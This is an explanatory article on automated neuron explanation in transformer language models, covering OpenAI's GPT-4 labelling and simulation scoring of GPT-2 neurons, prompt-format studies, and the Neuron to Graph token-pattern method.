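# Automated neuron explanation tools and where their explanations fail

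## What a neuron is and what it means to explain one

Automated neuron explanation is a group of techniques for finding out what the neurons in a language model do. Neurons are the model's smallest working parts. A program picks one, gathers the passages of text that activate it most strongly, and produces a short label or pattern that summarizes them. The techniques belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the insides of trained models, and most of them date from 2023 or later. Most of the labels describe what activates a neuron. People who study a model usually also want to know how an active neuron affects the model's output, and it isn't obvious how much knowing what activates the neuron helps with that.

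### From tokens to neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) compares such a vector to a longitude and latitude. The vector marks a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where related words like "cat" and "dog" are close together.

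Nearly every current language model is a transformer, which passes this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total, called the residual stream, is the model's internal state at that point in the text. After the last layer, a matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

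The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can take in information from a noun ten words back. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron"; many papers call them feed-forward layers) work on each position separately. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), but researchers study them less than their size would suggest.

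An MLP layer stretches the incoming vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple function to each number, and squeezes the list back down to the original size. Each slot in that longer list is a neuron, and the number in it after the function is the neuron's activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and many other papers write the layer's output as a sum over neurons. With $x$ for the incoming vector:

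$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i + b, \qquad a_i(x) = \phi(k_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The vector $k_i$ holds neuron $i$'s input weights. Its dot product with the internal state $x$ is large when $x$ points in the direction of $k_i$. In the simplest case, the function $\phi$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vector $v_i$ holds the neuron's output weights, and $b$ and $c_i$ are constants.

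A toy neuron in three dimensions, with the constants omitted, could have $k = (1, -1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 0.5, 0)$. If the internal state is $(3, 1, 5)$, the activation is 3 − 1 = 2, and the neuron adds $(0, 1, 0)$ to the residual stream. If the state is $(1, 3, 5)$, the dot product is −2, ReLU makes it zero, and the neuron adds nothing. Training fixes $v$, so only the amount of it that the neuron adds varies from one token to the next.

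Every neuron has a reading side and a writing side, which Geva and colleagues call keys and values, by analogy with a lookup table. Newer models give each neuron a second reading vector and multiply the two results together, but the writing side keeps the same form. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the activation of such a neuron can be strongly negative as well as positive, and that when it is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector.

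### Two things an explanation can describe

An input-side explanation describes which texts make $a_i$ large. An output-side explanation describes how the model's output changes when the neuron adds $a_i v_i$. The formula does not link the two, since $k_i$ and $v_i$ are separate weights. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that input-side work is the most common kind and note that studies relating the two sides are rare.

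A label can correctly describe what activates a neuron without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gave an example in 2023. A neuron that activates on periods might be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. Either neuron would have the same top passages and get the same label, "periods".

Telling them apart requires looking at the neuron's output. A capital-letter neuron should raise the scores of capitalised tokens at the very next position. A counting neuron would more likely write information that later layers use, and its effect might appear only in certain cases, such as when a user has asked for exactly three sentences. Its output vector could look like noise when compared with the vocabulary.

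Geva and colleagues measured how often the text that activates a neuron matches the token it promotes, using a small 16-layer model. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the model's final matrix to rank the vocabulary by how much the neuron promotes each token. Then they checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. The rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5% at its highest. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most neurons don't show it.

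That test is harsh because it demands an exact match on a single token. Geva and colleagues also suspected that the early layers use a different representation from the one the final matrix decodes, which would make the test unfair to those layers. For some neurons, the inputs and outputs do agree closely. One in layer 15 promotes the word "part", and "part" was the next word in 92% of its top 50 passages (as in "owing in large part"). A label based on that neuron's inputs would more or less describe its output too.

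A neuron can also have one clear effect on the output even when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds the token "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

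### Ablation and steering

Projecting a neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary shows only the neuron's direct effect on the next token. It doesn't show how later layers use the neuron's contribution, which researchers usually study by changing the neuron's activation while the model runs.

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average, and seeing what changes in the output. If the probability of a capital letter drops when you ablate the period neuron, you have learned that the neuron affects that prediction, which passages alone could not show. If nothing changes, the neuron may still contribute, because other neurons may have the same effect. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

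Researchers also ablate neurons in bulk to see how much weak activations matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9%. This is decent evidence for looking at a neuron's strongest activations first.

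More than a handful of neurons matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that 23 open models needed on each token, allowing a 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. One neuron's label therefore covers a very small part of what the model uses on a token.

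In steering, you force a neuron to a high activation and read the text the model then writes. A neuron only adds multiples of one fixed vector, so Shone and Dunlap (2026) treat it as a ready-made steering vector whose strength depends on the context. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that such vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do. However, a forced activation may be far higher than any that ordinary text produces, so steering can show what a neuron is able to do but not necessarily what it normally does.

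### Labelling neurons by hand

The older method observes the neuron without intervening on it. You run the model over a large collection of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and look for what the passages with the highest activations have in common. These passages are the neuron's top-activating examples, and almost every tool for explaining neurons starts from them.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of their model's 65,536 neurons, ten from each layer, and pulled the 25 passages from the training text that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing then wrote down every pattern that appeared in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one neuron's passages all ended in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, the patterns were more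 often about meaning. One neuron's passages were about TV shows but shared no particular wording.

Neuroscope, a website by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, provides raw material for explaining neurons. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) describes it as a database of the 20 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, that most activate each neuron in 25 models. (Gerstner and Schütze give the length as 2,048 tokens.) The models are small by current standards and include four versions of GPT-2. To find the passages, Nanda ran each model on between 1.7 billion and 9 billion tokens of web text, code or both. One of the odder neurons, in a single-layer model, fires on "the" after "love" in what look like comments on arts-and-crafts blogs.

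Reading such a page can help someone guess what a neuron responds to, but it is a poor way to check the guess. Twenty passages about forks could lead one reader to write "forks" and another "cutlery", and the passages alone won't show which label is right. Garde and colleagues warn that a neuron's behaviour on its top examples may not represent its general behaviour. Drawing the examples from a different text collection can also change the label.

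### When one neuron has several triggers

The graduate students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which makes it hard to describe a neuron with one label. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. In a well-known example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". If a model works like that, neuron 1 has no meaning of its own to explain.

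Many researchers therefore switched from labelling neurons to labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single thing. The best-known demonstration of steering also used an SAE feature. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic added a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to its model Claude's internal state at every word, and according to Lee, the resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer.

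SAEs have since come to look somewhat less promising. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and that features that looked precise turned out to be vague. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that a transformer's own feed-forward layers are almost as easy to interpret as SAEs.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who had helped make polysemanticity famous, argues more bluntly that superposition was a misreading. On this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are treated separately.

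Nanda objects that Cammarata's standard for deciding that a neuron has a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The share of neurons that can be interpreted depends heavily on the tools and standards used. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. For the same network, Cammarata now puts the figure at about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports.

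### Why people can't do this by hand

Explaining every neuron by hand would take years, even if each had only one clear meaning. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and Llama-3-8B, a small model by today's standards, has 458,752. For *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, a project on the forum LessWrong, one graphics processor took about 12 hours to run 4 million examples through Llama-3-8B and save the top 32 snippets for every neuron, more than 14 million in total. A person who spent five minutes on each neuron would need about 19 years of full-time work, and would end up with untested guesses about which inputs activate each neuron.

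Geva and colleagues labelled 160 neurons, about a quarter of one percent of the neurons in a comparatively small model. To cover more neurons, OpenAI used GPT-4 to interpret them in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023).

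## OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to label and score GPT-2 neurons

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write and grade a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The grading has arguably mattered more than the explanations, most of which were poor, because it gave researchers a numerical score for how well an explanation fits a neuron.

Cammarata first had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders, a colleague at OpenAI, came up with the scoring method. OpenAI presented the project as part of its plan to automate alignment research. The company hoped to eventually interpret its largest models and catch safety problems in them, but said the technique was still far from detecting anything like dishonesty.

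The procedure uses GPT-2 XL as the subject model and GPT-4 as both the explainer and the simulator. The explainer reads evidence about a GPT-2 XL neuron and writes a description of it, and the simulator predicts the neuron's activations from that description.

### Writing the explanation

OpenAI first ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of excerpts from its training data and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. Accounts of the numbers differ. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, with the top five shown to GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. The figures of five and 20 may both be right, because the LessWrong post *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, which followed OpenAI's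 protocol, kept the top 20 fragments for each unit and showed GPT-4 five of them. If GPT-4 saw five excerpts of 64 tokens, it based each explanation on about 320 tokens out of more than three million.

GPT-4 receives each excerpt as a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by a tab and the neuron's activation on that token. OpenAI's code rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Negative activations become 0, which loses very little information in GPT-2, whose activation function never goes below about −0.17, but would hide half the behaviour of a neuron whose activations can be strongly negative.

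GPT-4's prompt contains instructions, then a few worked examples, each with activations and a good explanation, and finally the new neuron's excerpts. The instructions describe each neuron as looking for "some particular thing" and call for a one-sentence explanation of what that is, without a list of example words. They are therefore written as if each neuron had one trigger. If three of a neuron's top five excerpts are about baseball and two are about tax law, GPT-4 has to ignore some of them or use a phrase vague enough to cover both topics.

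The code supplies the opening words of each GPT-4 explanation. InfoQ's *OpenAI is Using GPT-4 to Explain Neurons' Behavior in GPT-2* (2023) gives an example from the original project: "the main thing this neuron does is find phrases related to community". Later versions of the code use the opening "this neuron activates for", which is more accurate because GPT-4 is shown only where the neuron activates, not what effect the activation has.

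### Predicting activations from the explanation

OpenAI tests the explanation "phrases related to community" by giving it to the simulator with some new text, but without the neuron's activations. The simulator's instructions are to predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token, with a reminder that most activations will be 0.

OpenAI's code predicts the activations for a whole excerpt at once. It writes the word "unknown" where each activation would go, then reads the probabilities that the simulator assigned to the numbers 0 to 10 at that position. The prediction is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. If the simulator gives a 10% chance to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the predicted activation is 1.1. This method requires the simulator's token probabilities. OpenAI's public interface didn't provide them for GPT-4, so Lee and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as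 their simulator.

The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$ over all the tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here is the calculation for the "community" label on a six-token text. All the activations are invented.

| Token | Our | neighbours | held | a | street | party |
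|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Both rows average 3. Subtracting 3 from each value leaves −3, 5, −3, −3, 1, 3 for the real activations and −3, 6, −2, −3, −1, 3 for the predictions. The products of these pairs sum to 62. The squares sum to 62 for the real activations and 68 for the predictions, so the score is 62 / √(62 × 68), or about 0.95.

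Correlation ignores scale, so the score would still be 0.95 if the simulator had halved all its predictions. This is useful because the simulator has no information about whether a 10 corresponds to a real activation of 2 or 20.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran two sanity checks on correlation and 17 other metrics, testing whether each metric detects when a description misses some correct cases or includes incorrect ones. Most of the commonly used metrics failed at least one check, but correlation was among the five that passed both.

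### Choosing the text to score on

The same label can get very different scores on different text. It can be scored on top-activating examples for the neuron that the explainer didn't see, or on random text. OpenAI also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine the two. The LessWrong replication calculated this score as a single correlation over five top-activating fragments the explainer hadn't seen and five random ones.

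Suppose the random half of the test for the "community" neuron is "The council fined two local firms", and the neuron stays at 0 throughout. Using the label, the simulator predicts 6 for "council", 6 for "local" and 0 elsewhere. This text can't be scored alone, because correlation is undefined when the real activations don't vary. Pooling it with the first six tokens lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.69. The label was too broad, which could not be seen from the text about the neighbours' street party.

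Random text is the more realistic test, but Atkinson and Feucht point out that neurons activate rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any of a neuron's activity. Random text can also include a polysemantic neuron's other triggers, which a one-sentence explanation could not cover. Bills and colleagues listed neurons that did well on random text as possibly responding to only one thing.

Top-and-random scoring is lenient by comparison. Half the scored text comes from a neuron's most extreme excerpts, though the top 20 out of 50,000 make up only 0.04% of the model's input. A simulator can also score fairly well just by predicting high activations for the top excerpts and low ones for the random excerpts, even if it gets many individual tokens wrong.

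Leo Gao, another member of the team, noticed early on that GPT-4's explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that later worked on scoring methods, explains why simulation often fails to penalise this. If a neuron activates on "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator could mark "stop" everywhere and still get a high correlation. This is consistent with the sanity checks, because correlation penalises false alarms only if the scored text contains places where they could happen. Ten fragments probably won't include "stop" in a context where the neuron stays inactive.

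One remedy is to test more text with a method that needs less compute. In EleutherAI's "detection" test, a language model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the unit, instead of making predictions for individual tokens. The passages come from each tenth of the unit's activation range, plus 20 random ones that don't activate it. Another remedy is to generate new text from the explanation and measure whether it activates the unit. In SASC, a method Atkinson and Feucht describe, a language model writes the text, and the score is how much it raises the unit's activation compared with unrelated text. If the explanation is too broad, much of the new text will leave the unit inactive. On artificial units with known answers, SASC found the right explanation 88% of the time.

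EleutherAI's sampling also includes the middle of the activation range, which top-and-random scoring mostly skips. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. They studied image models, so the numbers may not apply to GPT-2. But if GPT-2 neurons behave similarly, a label could describe a neuron's top examples perfectly and still miss most of the inputs where the neuron affects the model's output.

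### Putting the simulated activations into the model

Correlation gives equally large errors the same weight on every token. Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter test, ablation scoring, which gives more weight to errors that change the model's output.

The test runs GPT-2 XL on the same text in three ways. The first run is normal. In another, the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations. In the last, the neuron stays fixed at its average activation, which is an ordinary ablation. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as:

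$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's set of next-token probabilities on a text $x$. The terms $m(x, n{=}s(x))$ and $m(x, n{=}\mu)$ are the probabilities when neuron $n$'s activations are replaced by the simulated ones and by the neuron's average, respectively. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. AvgJSD averages it over the tokens of a text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over texts.

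As another made-up example, suppose that fixing the neuron at its average shifts the output by 0.010 and that using the simulated activations shifts it by 0.004. The score is then 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations can replace the real ones without changing the output. A score of 0 means that they are no better than the average, and a negative score means that they are worse. Scale matters this time, so OpenAI's code first has to convert the simulator's 0-to-10 predictions into the neuron's real units.

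A label can get a high ablation score without describing what the neuron does to the model's output, even though the test looks at that output. If we replaced a neuron's output vector $v_i$ with a completely different one and left its input weights alone, the neuron would still activate on the same tokens, so GPT-4 would write the same label and the simulator would make the same predictions. If those predictions were nearly perfect before the swap, they still would be, and the label would pass again despite the neuron's entirely different effect. It would pass both times because the model's own weights turn the simulated activation into the effect. For example, the label "periods" would pass for both the capital-letter neuron and the sentence counter.

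A high ablation score shows that the activations predicted from the label are accurate where they affect the model's output, which a high correlation score doesn't guarantee. The test takes a lot of compute because the subject model has to process the text again for each neuron. The score may also be unstable for a neuron that hardly affects the output, since it is then one tiny number divided by another.

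Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Atkinson and Feucht describe ablation scoring as proposed but not used. That is a bit harsh, since the paper by Bills and colleagues credits Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing with running ablation-scoring experiments, but the scores that people quote for GPT-2's neurons are correlations.

The team also worried that using GPT-4 to grade its own explanations could reward ones that work as a sort of code, helping the simulator predict activations without making sense to a person. To check, they asked people to judge explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

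### How good the explanations were

By OpenAI's own account, most of the explanations were bad. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. The score is a correlation, so squaring it shows that a typical explanation in that layer accounted for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Lee and colleagues got a similar average, 0.12, when they used GPT-4 and OpenAI's prompt to explain ten random neurons from each of the 48 layers, although their simulator was weaker.

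OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), a Stanford audit of the method, describes these as the top 0.6% of neurons, which works out at roughly 1,700 to 2,000. That is consistent with "over 1,000", but well above what the phrase suggests. By either count, more than 99% of the neurons fell short of 0.8. The audit also found that even the high-scoring explanations are unreliable guides to when a neuron activates.

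OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Exceptions included a neuron for phrases about certainty and confidence and another for things done correctly. The team also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well.

The OpenAI researchers used a simple baseline to help decide which neurons to examine more closely. For each neuron, they built a lookup table of its average activation on every token in the vocabulary. The table ignores context, so it predicts the same activation for "bank" whether the text is about rivers or money. If the table predicts a neuron well, the neuron is probably just detecting certain tokens, and GPT-4's explanation adds little. Neurons are more promising when GPT-4's explanation predicts them well but the table doesn't, because they must be using context. Mossing found many of the less trivial neurons this way,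 including some that respond to similes.

Scores were lower in the later layers. Lee and colleagues report that the 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in early layers. This makes sense if early neurons tend to detect particular words and later ones respond to something more abstract, which five short excerpts may not be enough to identify.

Scores also fell steeply as the subject model got bigger. OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain. The drop complicates OpenAI's argument that the approach would get better as AI did. Average scores did rise with more capable explainers, but Atkinson and Feucht describe that improvement as slow and the drop from larger subject models as significant. If both trends continued, each new model would be harder to explain than the last, and explainers wouldn't improve fast enough to compensate.

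A neuron with a low score may still have a clear meaning. Lee and colleagues attribute the failures partly to neurons that have no simple function and partly to the method. Cammarata later estimated that about 70% of a sample of neurons from the same network can be interpreted. If we accept Cammarata's standard, the method would be the larger cause.

### Trying to get better explanations

Bills and colleagues raised the scores by having GPT-4 revise its explanations. They asked it for possible counterexamples, ran these through the subject model, and had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation using the real activations. For the invented "community" neuron, GPT-4 might propose a sentence about a town council. The neuron would stay at 0, and GPT-4 could then narrow the label to social gatherings. This method addresses the broad labels because it tests near misses, which the top examples leave out.

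OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations by hand. GPT-4's explanations were worse than the contractors', and it didn't match people at simulating neuron activations from explanations. The team also trained subject models with different activation functions, which improved the explanation scores, but this doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

Lee and colleagues, a group including Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng of UC San Diego, tried changing the explainer's prompt. Putting a number after every token takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself and makes it hard to read. They tested four simpler formats:

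- **Summary** gives the plain excerpt, followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most (the top 10%).
- **Highlight** puts square brackets around those tokens in the text.
- **HS** does both.
- **AVHS** does both and adds the activation values of the highlighted tokens.

The scores below are for random neurons. Five of the paper's authors rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

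| Prompt | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| HS | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| AVHS | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, every new format beat the original, and Summary did best by a clear margin. With GPT-4, the differences in score were not statistically significant. The simpler prompts therefore mainly make the cheaper GPT-3.5 about as good an explainer as GPT-4, using less than half the tokens, but they don't raise scores much above 0.12.

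The raters gave GPT-4's explanations around 4.4 out of 5. They were judging relatively interpretable neurons, whose original explanations had scored above 0.35, but even for neurons of that kind GPT-4's new explanations averaged only about 0.23 in simulation. The weaker simulator may account for some of the gap. Still, it seems that an explanation can look right to an expert who can see the neuron's activations and yet be a poor guide to what the neuron will do on other text. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues also argue in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced ratings are unreliable because they typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations.

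The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows that conflicting labels for the same neuron can receive similar ratings. For neuron 674 in layer 42, GPT-4 wrote "phrases implying successful achievement or performance" when given OpenAI's prompt and "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement" when given the AVHS prompt. Raters gave the first label 4.6 and the second 4.8. The labels can't both be right, because a sentence like "the team played terribly" fits the second but not the first. The Summary prompt produced a label about conversational idioms, which raters gave 2.6.

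Changing the explainer can have an even larger effect. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, still offers OpenAI's 2023 method. Its page *oai_token-act-pair* notes that a developer modified the method to work with newer models. For one GPT-2 Small neuron, Neuronpedia lists a GPT-4 Turbo label about names of people or places, and a GPT-5 label that mentions a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. The neuron's page shows no score for either label.

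### Searching for directions that are easier to explain

If neurons are hard to explain because each one mixes several concepts, combinations of neurons might be easier to explain. Bills and colleagues tested this in layer 10, using combinations called directions. A direction assigns a weight to each of the layer's 6,400 neurons, and its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A single neuron is a direction with one weight set to 1 and the rest set to 0.

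The search starts from a random direction. GPT-4 explains it and simulates its activations, as it would for a neuron. The program then holds the simulated activations constant and adjusts the direction to increase the correlation between them and the direction's real activations. GPT-4 writes a new explanation for the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats. The search therefore also changes the direction to fit the explanation, whereas the usual method changes only the explanation.

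The directions it found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, a score of 0.718 is better than the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons.

This is good evidence that layer 10 contains information GPT-4 can describe, even though most of the layer's neurons don't align with that information. It is much weaker evidence about how GPT-2 works. With the simulated activations held constant, adjusting the weights is essentially a regression, and 6,400 adjustable weights can fit many targets. GPT-2 may never use the resulting direction as a unit. Unlike a neuron, the direction has no output vector of its own, and the only support for it is that its label fits well.

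Researchers soon applied the same scoring to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which find directions without being given an explanation to look for. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* states its result in its title. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise concluded that SAE features are much easier to interpret than neurons, even when only the strongest neuron activations are kept. OpenAI also turned to SAEs, and wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that activations inside a language model seem to represent many concepts at once. However, a later finding that feed-forward layers are almost as interpretable as SAEs suggests that the comparison depends on the method.

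### A bug in the data, and the limits OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI released the explanations, their scores and the activation data for every neuron. In July 2023, it added explanations for GPT-2 Small using a slightly different method, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable.

On August 30, 2023, the team disclosed a bug in how it had run the GPT-2 models. It had used a faster version of their activation function, GELU, that gives slightly different results, so the activations behind the explanations and simulations were slightly wrong. For GPT-2 Small, the median error was 0.009, and one activation in a hundred was off by more than 0.084, according to the project's notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*. This probably made little difference to the labels. If a neuron's highest activation is 5, each step on GPT-4's scale is worth 0.5, so an error of 0.009 would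 rarely change the number that GPT-4 saw. The errors could matter more to anyone who reuses the raw activations, especially weak ones.

OpenAI also acknowledged that a short sentence may be unable to describe a neuron that has many triggers or represents a concept people have no word for, and that the procedure takes a lot of computing power. At 2,338 tokens per prompt, explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL once requires giving GPT-4 about 718 million tokens, before any simulation or revision.

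OpenAI also warned that its explanations don't cover the mechanism behind a neuron's behaviour. The explanations describe a correlation between text and activations, so one with a high score could fail badly on text unlike the text used for scoring. Suppose a neuron detects a formatting style that appears mostly in recipes in the training data. The explanation "recipes" could score well but fail to predict that the neuron would also activate on a legal document with the same layout.

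The explanations also leave out the neuron's effects on the rest of the model. For each neuron, OpenAI's data release does list the tokens that the neuron's output vector promotes and suppresses most, calculated much as Geva and colleagues did. It also lists the neuron's strongest connections to neurons in other layers, calculated from one neuron's output weights and the other's input weights. GPT-4 wrote its explanations without these lists.

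## Neuron to Graph and explanations made of token patterns

OpenAI's explanations are sentences, so testing one requires a language model to predict the neuron's activations from it. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, N2G, that instead turns a neuron's top-activating examples into patterns of tokens, such as "everyone" followed by "except". A simple program can then predict the neuron's activations on a new text by searching it for those patterns.

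### From a passage to a pattern

One neuron in the paper, from layer 1 of a small model, activates on "except" when certain other words, apparently including "everyone", come before it. This follows the caption. According to the main text, the neuron activates on "everyone" with "except" as context, but the caption is probably right because "everyone" is more likely to come before "except" in English. The passage and activations below are invented, but the steps are N2G's.

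Suppose one of the neuron's top passages contains "The whole office got the email, and everyone except Dan replied". N2G first finds the token with the highest activation, which Foote and colleagues call the pivot. Here it is "except", with an activation of 8. N2G then drops everything after the pivot, because later tokens can't affect its activation in this kind of model.

N2G then prunes the passage. It runs the model on the pivot alone and adds back the preceding tokens one at a time until the pivot's activation is at least half its value in the full passage. If "except" has an activation of 8 in the full passage, 1 alone and 6 in "everyone except", pruning stops at "everyone except".

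N2G then measures how much each remaining token matters. It replaces the token with a meaningless padding token and checks the pivot's activation again. If $a$ is the activation before the replacement and $a_{\text{masked}}$ the activation after it, the token's importance is:

$$I = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{masked}}}{a}$$

If replacing "everyone" cuts the activation from 6 to 1, the importance of "everyone" is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. *Neuron to Graph* prints the fraction upside down, which would give 1 − 6/1 = −5 and make the most important words score lowest. The formula used here matches that paper's description in words and the formula printed in *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and shorter paper on the method. *N2G* sets the importance threshold at 0.75, so a token counts as important only if replacing it removes at least three quarters of the activation.

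Ten passages may contain only a few of the words that could replace "everyone", so N2G tests others. It blanks out each important context token and uses DistilBERT, a small language model trained to fill in blanks, to predict likely replacements. N2G then runs the subject model on each new version and keeps those where the pivot's activation is at least half its value in the pruned text. Suppose DistilBERT predicts "nothing", "all" and "London", with activations of 5, 4 and 1. N2G keeps "nothing except" and "all except" and discards "London except".

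N2G replaces the context but not the pivot, so if the neuron also activates on "besides", the graph will include that word only if it is the pivot in one of the passages.

### Storing the patterns and predicting activations

N2G stores the surviving patterns in a trie, a tree in which patterns that start the same way share a branch. It stores them backwards, with activating tokens such as "except" at the top level and the tokens that must come before them on the levels below, nearest first. Any token that fell below the importance threshold becomes a wildcard, which matches any token. At the end of each pattern, N2G records the neuron's activation divided by its maximum on the training data. If that maximum is 8, "everyone except" gets 0.75, "nothing except" about 0.63 and "all except" 0.5.

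To predict the activation on a token in new text, the program checks whether the token is in the top level of the trie. If so, it steps back through the text and down the trie at the same time. Each time it reaches the end of a pattern, it has a match. It returns the highest value among the matches, or 0 if there are none. (In the earlier paper, it returns the value for the longest match.) In "all except the last", the word "except" gets 0.5. In "nobody except Ann", it gets 0 because "nobody" isn't in the trie, though the real neuron may well activate there.

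N2G draws the trie as a graph for human readers, with activating tokens in red and context tokens in blue. The drawing leaves out the wildcards, which makes it easier to read but less strict than the trie. Each wildcard stands for exactly one token, so if the trie contains "everyone", a wildcard and "except", it matches "everyone else except" but not "everyone in Leeds except". The drawing shows only "everyone" leading to "except".

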